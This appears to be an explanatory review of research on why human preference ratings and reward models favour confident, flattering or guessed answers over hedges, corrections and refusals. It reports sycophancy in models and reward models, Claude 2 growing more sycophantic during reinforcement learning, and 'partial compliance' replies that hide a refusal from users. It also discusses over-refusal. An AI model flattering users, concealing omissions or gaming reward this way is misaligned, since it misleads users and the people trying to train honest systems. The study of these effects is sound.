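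Nobody paid anything, and people often overstate what they would spend when the money is imaginary. A bigger limitation for hidden failures is that raters can put a high price only on a difference they see. In one published example, a rater would have paid a great deal to replace an answer that consisted only of "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error no rater would overlook. But a rater who wrongly believed that Adam Kalai was born on 3 July would offer to pay for an answer that gave that date, and the offer would give the error more weight.

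### A worked example with a confident style

This example uses invented numbers to show the combined effect of raters missing failures and comparisons not recording the size of a preference. Raters compare a confident answer with a hedged one that is otherwise equal. The confident style adds 0.3 to an answer's score. The confident answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, and an error that the rater notices lowers its score by 5. The hedged answer always scores 0 because it never claimed to be sure.

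If raters notice 20 percent of the errors, they see one in 2 percent of all comparisons. The confident answer is then 4.7 behind and wins only 0.9 percent of the time. In the other 98 percent of comparisons it is 0.3 ahead and wins 57.4 percent of the time. Its overall share of wins is:

0.98 × 57.4% + 0.02 × 0.9% = 56.3%

If raters notice every error, the share falls, but not by much:

0.90 × 57.4% + 0.10 × 0.9% = 51.8%

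The average value of the confident style is now 0.3 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.2. The confident answer still wins most comparisons, even though raters have all the facts and would be better off with the hedge on average.

Now suppose the reward model can detect a confident style but not an error. It has to give confidence a single score that fits the confident style's overall win rate. For a win rate of 51.8 percent, that score is ln(0.518 / 0.482), or about +0.07, so the reward model favours a style that does harm on average.

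| Errors that raters notice | Average value to raters, counting only noticed errors | Wins for the confident answer | Score for confidence if the reward model sees only style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 57.4% | 0.30 |
| 20 percent | 0.20 | 56.3% | 0.25 |
| 50 percent | 0.05 | 54.6% | 0.19 |
| All | −0.20 | 51.8% | 0.07 |

An error presumably does the same harm whether or not a rater notices it, so the right score by the informed standard is −0.2 in every row. With 20 percent of errors noticed, the learned score is 0.45 too high. Pointing out every error to the raters would remove only 0.18 of that excess. The other 0.27 would remain because a vote doesn't record the size of the loss. Raising the harm from an error from 5 to 50 would lower the confident answer's win rate only from 51.8 to 51.7 percent.

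A theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) explains this result. "Hidden context" is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the answer contained an error. With hidden context, fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. When there are only two options, the one that wins more than half the votes gets the higher score, no matter how much worse it is in the comparisons it loses. In the example, the average value of confidence turns negative once raters see an error in more than 6 percent of comparisons, but the learned score stays positive until they see one in about 13 percent.

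A reward model that could detect the errors would do much better. If raters noticed all of them, it would give confident correct answers +0.3 and confident wrong answers −4.7, which average to the right value of −0.2. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that sycophantic answers can win nearly all their comparisons with corrections and still have the lower average score, as long as a rare kind of sycophantic answer loses almost every time. Their proof lets the reward model score each answer separately, so it can give the rare kind a very low score.

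However, raters can penalise only the errors they notice. If they notice 20 percent of errors, a confident wrong answer wins about 46 percent of its comparisons, because most raters treat it as correct. The reward model would learn a score of −0.15 for such answers instead of −4.7. The penalty for being wrong would shrink from 5 to about 0.45, less than a tenth of its proper size, even though raters caught a fifth of the errors.

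How closely real training resembles the example therefore depends on both the raters and the reward model. A reward model may well encode the fact that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, and could learn to penalise answers that say it is from a small number of careful votes. It is much less likely to encode a particular researcher's birthday, so it would score answers about such obscure facts mostly on style. Later training can then amplify even a small preference for confident answers.

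### When someone else bears the cost

A rater may see a failure and know exactly how much it matters, yet ignore it because it harms someone else. Hidden harms and harms to others are easy to confuse because many products have both. *Credence attributes*, a paper from the Australian state regulator Consumer Affairs Victoria, separates them by pointing out that not all hidden qualities are public goods. A trustworthy label would help shoppers who want antibiotic-free meat for their own health get it, but a dolphin-safe label on a tin of tuna won't sway a shopper who doesn't care about dolphins.

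Refusals of harmful requests raise the same problem as the tuna. Suppose the user who wants to track a former partner's phone values the help at 2, and the tracking harms the former partner by 10. If the user votes, the helpful answer beats the refusal 88 percent of the time. Payment figures would not help, because they would measure only how much the user wants the phone tracked. The ratings have the wrong sign by the social standard, because they count the user's gain of 2 and leave out the former partner's loss of 10.

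Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by defining the preferences they want to recover as the developer's. A developer who cares about the former partner can hire raters, tell them to count harm to outsiders, and train on their judgements instead of the user's. The raters gain nothing from the tracking, so they have no reason to resist the instruction.

Even disinterested raters can be unreliable judges of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues examined a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Raters who were more inconsistent than the median gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. If their low scores are mistakes, a developer who weights all raters equally will underestimate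 harm.

Part of the link may also come from the scale itself, since someone who gives almost every request a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The scores are for requests rather than choices between answers. Still, the figures suggest that replacing users with paid raters removes the conflict of interest but does not guarantee consistent judgements of harm.

### Calibration, refusal and honesty

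Of the three properties, only calibration closely fits the description "noticed only when missing". Raters give little credit for a justified hedge and may see it as weakness. They notice overconfidence only when they learn that a confident answer was wrong, which may happen long after the vote or never. Paired comparisons also don't record how much worse the losing answer was, so many small wins for a confident style can outweigh a few serious errors, as in the worked example. Both problems could in principle be fixed, and collecting feedback after people learn the outcome would directly address the first.

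Correct refusals of harmful requests are almost the opposite case. The user notices the refusal and has a reason to mark it down, but has no complaint when the model wrongly complies. A refusal because the model doesn't know the answer is more like calibration, since most users would want it if they could see that the alternative was an invented answer.

Honesty divides in a similar way. A made-up summary of a file the model never opened is an unseen failure, at least for a rater who has not read the file. An honest correction is fully visible, but people may dislike it at once. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. One reply says the user is basically right, and the other says muscle cannot turn into fat.

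Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might choose the false reply. The rater may share the user's mistake, in which case learning the facts should change the vote. Or the rater may know the truth and still prefer the reply that feels more supportive, so the facts may not be enough to change the vote. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person is most likely to hold the mistaken belief.

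They also measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. For each prompt with a mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Corrections scored higher on the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that raters always reward flattery. The measurement may also mix agreement with tone, because the instructions for the agreeing replies told the model to support the user and not to admit any possibility of error. Some of those replies may have scored well because they sounded warm or confident.

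## Experiments in which people rate answers

Researchers can make some answers false on purpose and then compare how people rate the true and false ones. They can also show different people a correct answer, a made-up answer or a refusal to the same question, to measure how heavily raters penalise a model for declining to answer.

### Refusing instead of guessing

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, ran such an experiment with 599 Americans from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They used 36 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a correct and a false answer to each. The refusals said only that the system was unable to answer.

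Each participant rated 18 answers, which appeared on the screen as if a chatbot were typing them. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. One of the groups with two refusals and one of the groups with four also saw a reason for each refusal, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted. In every group, half of the remaining answers were correct and half were false. Participants did not know that the researchers had planted false answers.

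On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, correct answers averaged about 3.75, false answers about 3.0 and refusals without a reason 1.23. The drop from a false answer to a refusal without a reason was more than twice the drop from a correct answer to a false one, so a model trained on ratings like these would learn to guess rather than refuse. Giving a reason raised the score for refusals to 1.91 when there were only two of them. When there were four, it raised the score only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could easily be chance.

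Participants also rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones (3.06 versus 3.86 in one typical group). Nahar and colleagues conclude that people were not simply mistaking false answers for true ones, and that they value a definite answer even when they doubt it.

The averages don't show that anyone preferred a known falsehood to a refusal. The 3.06 average is in the middle of the scale and probably mixes ratings from people who believed a false answer with ratings from people who saw through it. The satisfaction scores would fit if people saw through about 31 percent of the false answers, disliked those as much as a refusal, and liked the rest as much as a correct answer. The accuracy scores give a similar figure, 28 percent, if people gave the lowest possible score to every false answer they saw through.

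As with sycophancy, learning the facts should change people's ratings if they had believed the false answers, but perhaps not if they want some answer even when they suspect it is wrong. Looking only at the false answers that a participant had marked as inaccurate would help to distinguish these two explanations.

The design also limits what the refusal scores show, because every question had a correct answer that the models could give. A refusal was therefore more like an over-refusal than a correct refusal, and a participant who knew the answer had good reason to mark it down. A refusal to guess an obscure researcher's birthday might get a better score.

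Each participant saw only one reply to each question, so nobody chose between a false answer and a refusal. Nahar and colleagues explain why the results matter for RLHF by imagining a user who asks for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and prefers "State College", which is wrong, to an admission of uncertainty. This is a plausible guess, but the experiment did not include such a paired comparison. A rater who saw both replies side by side might become suspicious of the confident answer, or might find the refusal even less useful.

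Participants also lost nothing by believing a false answer. People who had to act on the answer, for example by taking a dose of medicine, might be more grateful for a refusal.

### Whether caution earns any credit

Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated the accuracy of the answers a chatbot did give about the same whether it refused never, twice or four times. Refusals could in principle have raised these ratings, if users had concluded that the chatbot answers only when it has good grounds.

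Participants may have been right to give the systems no credit for caution. Half of the remaining answers were false in every group, so the systems that refused some questions were no more reliable when they did answer. A better test would use a system that refused the questions it would otherwise get wrong, so that its remaining answers were more accurate and participants had a difference to notice.

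Refusals also did little to lower participants' opinions of the system as a whole. At the end, participants rated its competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, among other qualities, and the averages did not differ significantly between the groups. The exception was people who strongly dislike uncertainty, who gave the system that never refused 3.64 out of 5 and the other systems about 3.2. They were also worse than other participants at telling correct answers from false ones.

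A developer would see a large penalty for occasional refusals in ratings of single answers, which RLHF uses, but almost none when asking users about the product as a whole.

Although participants had just given refusals the lowest scores, after the session they agreed, with an average of 4.12 out of 5, that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information. The paper describes this item as reverse-coded. If 4.12 is the average of reversed scores, participants firmly disagreed with the statement, which seems unlikely. They apparently endorsed refusal in principle but disliked being refused, though they still did not know which answers had been false.

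### Refusing a harmful request

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied safety refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!*. Each of their 480 participants asked mock chatbots eight questions while imagining a motive the researchers had supplied. For the question "How do vaccines work?", the benign motive was completing an assignment as a medical student, and the malicious motive was writing a speech that would falsely call vaccines ineffective and harmful.

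GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance: a full answer, a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal with an offer to help with something related, and what the paper calls partial compliance. This last reply was deliberately vague, without mentioning that anything was left out. For some participants, the chatbots fully answered the benign questions and gave one of the other four replies to the malicious ones. For the rest, it was the other way round.

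Participants rated each reply on several seven-point scales, including how ethically appropriate it was. The type of reply accounted for 21.9 percent of the variation in these ratings, while the user's motive accounted for 0.04 percent. (The paper gives these shares as eta squared values of 0.219 and 0.0004.)

Motive alone should have little effect on average ratings, even if people can tell a correct refusal from an over-refusal and care about the difference. A malicious motive should make a refusal more appropriate and a full answer less appropriate, and these effects largely cancel out in an average over both kinds of reply. Zheng and colleagues also measured whether the reply suited the motive, and unsuitable replies scored 0.38 points lower. This accounted for 1.3 percent of the variation, far more than the motive alone but about a seventeenth as much as the type of reply.

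Another analysis in the paper lets the effect of each type of reply depend on the user's motive. Zheng and colleagues conclude from it that users with malicious motives react worse to refusals than users with benign ones, but their own estimates indicate the opposite. The analysis gives separate weights to the reply, the motive, each combination of the two, and whether the reply suited the motive. Because the reply and the motive together determine whether the reply was suitable, many different sets of weights fit the ratings equally well, and each weight means little on its own. Adding up the weights for each combination avoids this problem. The table shows these sums as differences from a full answer to a benign question.

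| Reply | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | −0.31 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Partial compliance | −0.66 | −0.87 | −1.56 | −1.58 |
| Refusal with a reason | −1.92 | −1.28 | −3.16 | −2.54 |
| Offer of related help | −2.02 | −1.72 | −3.01 | −2.80 |
| Bare refusal | −3.05 | −1.97 | −3.94 | −3.28 |

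Participants rated a bare refusal about 1.1 points higher for appropriateness and about 0.7 points higher for satisfaction when the motive behind the request was malicious. Even so, they rated a full answer to a malicious request as more appropriate than any kind of refusal.

Training would depend on this ordering. People rated a full answer 3.05 points more appropriate than a bare refusal when the user's motive was benign, and 1.66 points more appropriate when it was malicious. A reward model trained on such judgements would penalise refusals less when the user means harm, but would still score the full answer higher.

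The requests were very mild, however. Zheng and colleagues worded every question neutrally and screened every reply for harmful content. Other questions asked for classic jokes or the benefits of a balanced diet, which anyone can look up. Refusing to explain how vaccines work does almost nothing to stop a misleading speech, so a participant could reasonably think the chatbot should answer regardless of the user's motive. The same participants might judge a request for help tracking a former partner quite differently.

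Participants also rated the replies as if they had made the refused requests themselves. If they stayed in that role, which the researchers could not check, the study is a fair imitation of users pressing thumbs down. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, who judge replies to strangers' requests.

### The refusal that users liked best

Partial compliance did much better than the other ways of not answering. Its average satisfaction rating was 1.41 points below that of a full answer, compared with 3.45 points below for a bare refusal. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a way to keep users safe and satisfied.

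Partial compliance can mislead users, a problem the paper hardly discusses. The paper defines it as a reply that "appears cooperative" but leaves out what the user needs. The model never says that it is refusing, so a user may believe that it told them what it could. Participants did not seem to mind, or perhaps did not notice. For transparency, they rated partial compliance 0.94 points below a full answer and a refusal with a stated reason 1.10 points below, so the two seemed about equally open to them.

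Raters do not penalise the lack of honesty here, probably because they cannot see what the model left out. Training on such ratings could reduce the number of open refusals without making the model help with more requests.

The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested ranked replies differently from the participants. The researchers gave the same kinds of reply to five publicly available reward models, and also used GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often ranked last among the ways of refusing. Most of the models switched from ranking full answers above refusals to ranking them below when the prompt stated a malicious motive, and several put the bare refusal first. However, two of the five ranked full answers first on a separate set of harmful-sounding requests, whatever the motive.

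The paper presents this as a failure to learn what users want. For correct refusals it is more reassuring, because the reward model does not necessarily learn users' dislike of refusals.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues found in 2023 that crowdworkers miss more factual errors in assertive text. The models they used are now several generations old, but the experiment's design is still useful because it measured both how many errors the text contained and how many the raters found.

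The researchers gave each model a hidden instruction about style. One version told it to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another to answer in a cautious and uncertain way, as if it did not know the topic. Crowdworkers then marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true rate. These are the results, leaving out answers in which the model refused:

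| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers had the fewest errors and the cautious answers the most, but the reverse was true. The cautious answers had fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

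Raters counted about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in ordinary answers, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The worked example of a confident style assumed that raters notice 20 percent of errors, close to the figure for ordinary answers, however confident an answer sounds. If an assertive tone also hides errors, as it seems to have done here, ratings will favour confidence even more than the example suggests.

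Part of the reason may be that the crowdworkers were inattentive to their instructions. They were paid 60 pence for each pair of answers and were asked in the guidelines to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but asking was evidently not enough to make them check well.

Hosking and colleagues had a separate group give each answer an overall quality score without looking for particular errors. Answers that seemed more assertive tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. In another part of the study, the researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1 percent of the answers contained any, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

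The evidence on errors is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers sampled 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 for each, so the difference between 24.6 and 12.5 percent is roughly 14 answers with errors against 6. They also acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is large enough to remain credible despite these problems, but the exact proportions may not be reliable.

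The correlation with quality is harder to interpret, since being good may itself make an answer sound more assertive. Nahar and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that participants were more satisfied with answers that they thought the AI was more confident about. Participants also thought the AI was more confident about the correct answers, by about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Perceived confidence may therefore partly reflect how good an answer seems, and the newer result does not show whether confident wording by itself raises ratings.

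The cautious style was also a poor example of calibration. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given this instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin. The model feigned ignorance because the researchers had told it to, so a low rating for such an answer is fair.

### Uncertain advice from people

Research on human advisers suggests that people's opinion of an adviser depends heavily on how the adviser words a hedge. In the 11 studies reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 participants heard an adviser's opinion and then forecast an uncertain event. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another.

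In some of the studies, participants chose directly between two advisers, which is close to a preference rating. Most chose the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. But people disliked it when an adviser who otherwise sounded confident added "probably". In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were usually more willing to replace their own forecast with an adviser's when the adviser's came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value.

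These results count against the idea that people simply prefer certainty. They suggest that a chatbot could express doubt without losing votes if it did so informatively. A user learns more from "There is about a 70 percent chance of rain" than from "I'm not sure whether it will rain," which mostly makes the speaker seem unhelpful. The cautious answers in the 2023 experiment were much more like the second statement, which may be why they did badly.

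The adviser studies apply best to forecasts, medical prognoses and other questions that nobody can answer with certainty. An adviser who gives a probability for a future event sounds competent because everyone knows the event is uncertain. But somebody knows a person's date of birth, so a chatbot that replies "probably in autumn" reveals a gap in its own knowledge, and a rater may prefer a rival that seems to have no such gap. The studies are therefore weaker evidence that raters accept expressions of uncertainty on factual questions, where chatbots also make things up.

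### When the error comes to light

Psychology experiments about witnesses come closest to testing whether people penalize poor calibration only after it leads to an error. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge testimony from witnesses who were more or less confident. Confidence generally makes a witness more believable. But when participants learned of an error, it hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail than if the witness had expressed doubt about it. After an error, the less confident witness could even seem more credible.

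In a follow-up published in 2008, participants decided which of two witnesses to a car accident to believe. They favoured witnesses whose confidence had matched what they knew, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained their decisions. The researchers concluded that people rely on confidence when they have no other information, but stop once they have evidence of calibration.

This fits the pattern of a quality that people notice only when it is missing. Once participants knew about the error, they penalised the overconfident witness and also counted the other witness's earlier doubt in that witness's favour. People seem able to value calibration when they can see it, which suggests that low ratings for justified hedges come largely from missing information. By the informed standard, those ratings would undervalue calibration.

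People usually give preference ratings before any error comes to light. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants did not learn that some answers were false until they had finished rating, so they had little evidence about the system's calibration while rating the answers.

The comparison between jurors and paid raters has limits. Jurors expect to assess credibility, and they watch the same witness over several statements. Paid raters may see dozens of answers from models they cannot identify, so they cannot learn to distrust a particular model for being overconfident.

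### Flattery

The best experiments on sycophancy concern personal advice, where users may be in the wrong and not want to hear it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

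They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post, without knowing what the community had decided, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot to take either a favourable or an unfavourable view of the user's actions.

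Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. They also had more trust in the approving model's competence and integrity, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions (13 percent more likely in the live experiment).

In the live experiment, people rated the approving chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the disapproving one's on a seven-point scale. A rough calculation from the published margin of error suggests that a randomly chosen rating of the approving chatbot would beat one of the disapproving chatbot about 59 percent of the time. Many people therefore thought well of a chatbot that disagreed with them, but RLHF can amplify a preference of this size.

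In Shapira and colleagues' measurements of reward models, agreeing replies may have scored well because they sounded warm. One experiment by Cheng and colleagues helps address this problem because it varied tone separately, with each reply written in both a friendly and a neutral, machine-like version. Approval had a significant effect on rated quality but tone did not, so people were responding to what the reply said about them.

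However, the comparison was between two extremes. In the live experiment, the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng et al., 2025). It would have condemned even a user who had done nothing wrong, and that user would have been right to give it a low rating. This probably doesn't fully explain the difference in quality ratings, which was larger in the experiments with Reddit posts, where the disapproving reply agreed with the community's verdict.

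The experiment had no neutral reply to compare with the approving and disapproving ones, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore do not show whether approval raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them. This makes no difference to a reward model, but it matters to a developer looking for a better kind of answer. A reply that gently questioned the user's behaviour might lose far fewer votes than one that condemned it.

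### What flattery did to the people who liked it

Participants who read approving replies became more convinced that they had been right, by 62 and 43 percent in the two experiments with Reddit posts and by 25 percent in the live one. Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour, fell by 28 and 21 percent in the Reddit experiments and by 10 percent in the live one. Both effects were smallest in the live experiment, in which people talked about their own conflicts.

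Cheng and colleagues also looked at letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approving ones. The researchers measured intentions and practice letters, and did not follow participants to see whether they made up with a friend or relative.

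By the social standard, the ratings clearly leave out the other person in the conflict, who had an interest in an apology but did not get to rate the reply. There is independent reason to think that an apology was due in the experiments with Reddit posts. There is much less reason to think so in the real conflicts, because the researchers heard only one side. Some participants may have been right not to apologise.

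The informed standard is harder to apply. Participants often described the approving chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and Cheng and colleagues report that they mentioned objectivity about equally often whether the chatbot approved or disapproved. So they did not seem to realise they were being flattered, and their high ratings may have rested partly on a mistake about the kind of advice they were getting.

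Correcting that mistake might change the ratings, unless people enjoy approval even when they know it is automatic. Cheng and colleagues found that telling participants whether a reply came from a person or an AI did not significantly change its effect on their judgements, but this is different from telling them that the reply would have taken their side regardless. Participants in the live experiment learned that only in a debriefing, after they had given their ratings.

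## What existing preference datasets reward

Experiments like these use answers that researchers wrote or commissioned. Preference datasets record the kind of choices that developers train on. Several are public, so researchers can check which qualities are more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

### Turning choices into weights

Researchers first label the two answers in each pair, usually with the help of another language model. The labels record which answer is more polite, for example, or more truthful. Each label becomes a number: +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are level. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the raters' choices:

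P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap split into parts. Each f is the label for a feature, and each w is that feature's weight. As an invented example, suppose politeness has a weight of 0.1 and truthfulness 0.2. If A is more polite, B is more truthful and they are equal on everything else, the score gap is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and A wins 47.5 percent of the time.

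The weights are correlations, so they may not reflect what raters value. If models mostly hedge when they are wrong, hedged answers will lose often even if raters have nothing against hedging. Labelling correctness helps only to the extent that the labeller can spot errors, and an AI labeller may miss the same ones that raters miss. Adding labels can also hide an effect. If raters like agreement because it sounds empathetic, a regression that includes empathy will attribute much of agreement's effect to empathy.

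The researcher also has to think of a feature before testing it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into a small number of active features that people can describe in words. Their method separates the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its answers differ, from the preferences its raters expressed. In seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the predictive power of black-box models.

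### Agreement and truth in early data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) applied the regression to HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between answers from early chatbots. They took 15,000 pairs from its helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 label them for 23 features, including humour, politeness and truthfulness. The regression predicted the rater's choice on 71.3 percent of pairs it had not seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data reached about 72 percent, so the labels captured most of what that model had learned.

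Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though an authoritative tone predicted more in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. This corresponds to a score difference of about 0.24, slightly less than the 0.3 assumed for a confident style in the earlier worked example.

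Because the regression controlled for truthfulness, its result for agreement shows that raters preferred the more agreeable of two answers that GPT-4 rated equally truthful. Some of that preference is harmless, because the agreement feature covered users' stated preferences as well as their mistaken beliefs. A user who asks for a vegetarian recipe, for example, has good reason to prefer an answer that respects the request.

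The list of features did not include refusals or stated uncertainty. Even if it had, the regression might have missed them, because Sharma and colleagues built in a strong assumption that each weight is close to zero. By a rough calculation, if only 1,000 of the 15,000 pairs differed on a feature, raters would have to favour it in more than about 60 percent of those pairs before its estimated weight moved clearly away from zero. This assumption protects against chance patterns but also makes a rare safety property look unimportant.

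### A reward model facing misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It was trained for helpfulness on human choices, partly from the same dataset, and for harmlessness on AI judgements. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and compared replies that endorsed the user's misconception with replies that corrected it.

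The reward model scored the agreeing reply higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The 95 percent figure therefore reflects a penalty for short, unexplained answers as much as a reward for flattery.

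The comparison was also uneven because Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, while a person wrote the bare corrections. They graded difficulty by the probability Claude 2 itself assigned to each misconception being true. At the hardest level, the reward model's preference for agreement may therefore reflect the same factual error the user made rather than sycophancy.

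Another test suggests that the reward model sometimes favoured sycophantic replies even when it could identify truthful ones. The researchers put a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. With this addition, the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies.

Using the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When it was used to pick the best of up to 32 ordinary replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem and to praise a text because the user liked it. The model already showed some sycophancy before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed too.

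People did somewhat better than this might suggest. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They hadn't written the prompts, so they weren't defending their own beliefs. Their mistakes are more consistent with raters overlooking failures than with raters enjoying flattery.

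### Hedges and plain statements

The main evidence on calibration is *Relying on the Unreliable*, in which Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets for "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain". One of the datasets appears from its title to be synthetic, so some labels may not record a person's choice.

| Wording | Chosen texts containing it | Rejected texts containing it |
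|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not towards certainty. In direct comparisons, raters preferred texts that expressed uncertainty 8 percent less often than texts that expressed certainty and 9 percent less often than texts that expressed neither.

But raters also chose plain texts 9 percent more often than texts with strengtheners. They marked down weakeners and strengtheners by about the same amount relative to plain text, which weakens the claim that they are especially biased against uncertainty. The direct comparison between weakeners and strengtheners is better evidence for that claim.

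A preference for plain text can still work against calibration, because people treat a plain answer as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues ran a trivia game in which participants saw the opening words of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on nearly 90 percent of answers whose openings expressed certainty, with words like "certainly", and nearly 90 percent of those with plain openings. When the opening expressed uncertainty, they looked the answer up about 90 percent of the time. Raters who reward plain wording may therefore be rewarding unjustified confidence.

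The raters made a mistake only if the hedges they rejected were justified. A rater would be right, for example, to prefer "Paris" to "I think Paris may be the capital of France". The reported analysis does not separate needless hedges from useful ones.

The comparison of hedged and confident answers also doesn't account for errors in the answers. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express how certain they were on multiple-choice questions. The confident answers were right 53 percent of the time, and the hedged ones 32 percent. If the same held in the preference data, a rater who noticed every error and cared about nothing else would choose the hedged answer in only about 40 percent of pairs. That gap is bigger than the one Zhou and colleagues found in raters' preferences, so raters' dislike of wrong answers could in principle explain their whole result.

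A better test would compare two wrong answers, one hedged and one not. The hedged answer should usually rate higher by the informed standard, because it warns the user to check. If raters preferred the unhedged answer, they would be undervaluing the hedge.

Other versions of the trivia game show how useful well-placed hedges can be. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up themselves. They learned the outcome after each question. When every confident answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong, participants made the right decision 97 percent of the time.

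Another group, which saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, made the right decision only 86 percent of the time on questions where wording matched correctness. A group that instead saw five hedged right answers recovered almost completely, to 98 percent, although it did worse than the group that saw confident wrong answers while the mismatches lasted. Each group had only 25 people, and real chatbots never hedge this perfectly. Still, hedges in the game are clearly useful to people who act on an answer and learn the result, which preference raters seldom do.

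For the fourth piece of evidence, Zhou and colleagues took a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on these datasets, and used it to score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing uncertainty −1.86. If these were ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, a plain opening would beat an uncertain one 99.7 percent of the time.

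The preference in the datasets was much weaker than that, with a gap of 9 percent. Training may have exaggerated this small bias, but the test also used openings that contained no city, so the reward model was scoring fragments unlike the full answers in its training data. The scores show the direction of the model's preference, but they are a poor guide to how heavily it would penalise a hedge inside a complete answer.

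### Agreement when the user is wrong

The strongest evidence against a general taste for flattery comes from a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026). Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so the researchers had an AI grader judge whether each user's claims were valid before it scored how strongly each answer agreed, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit approval).

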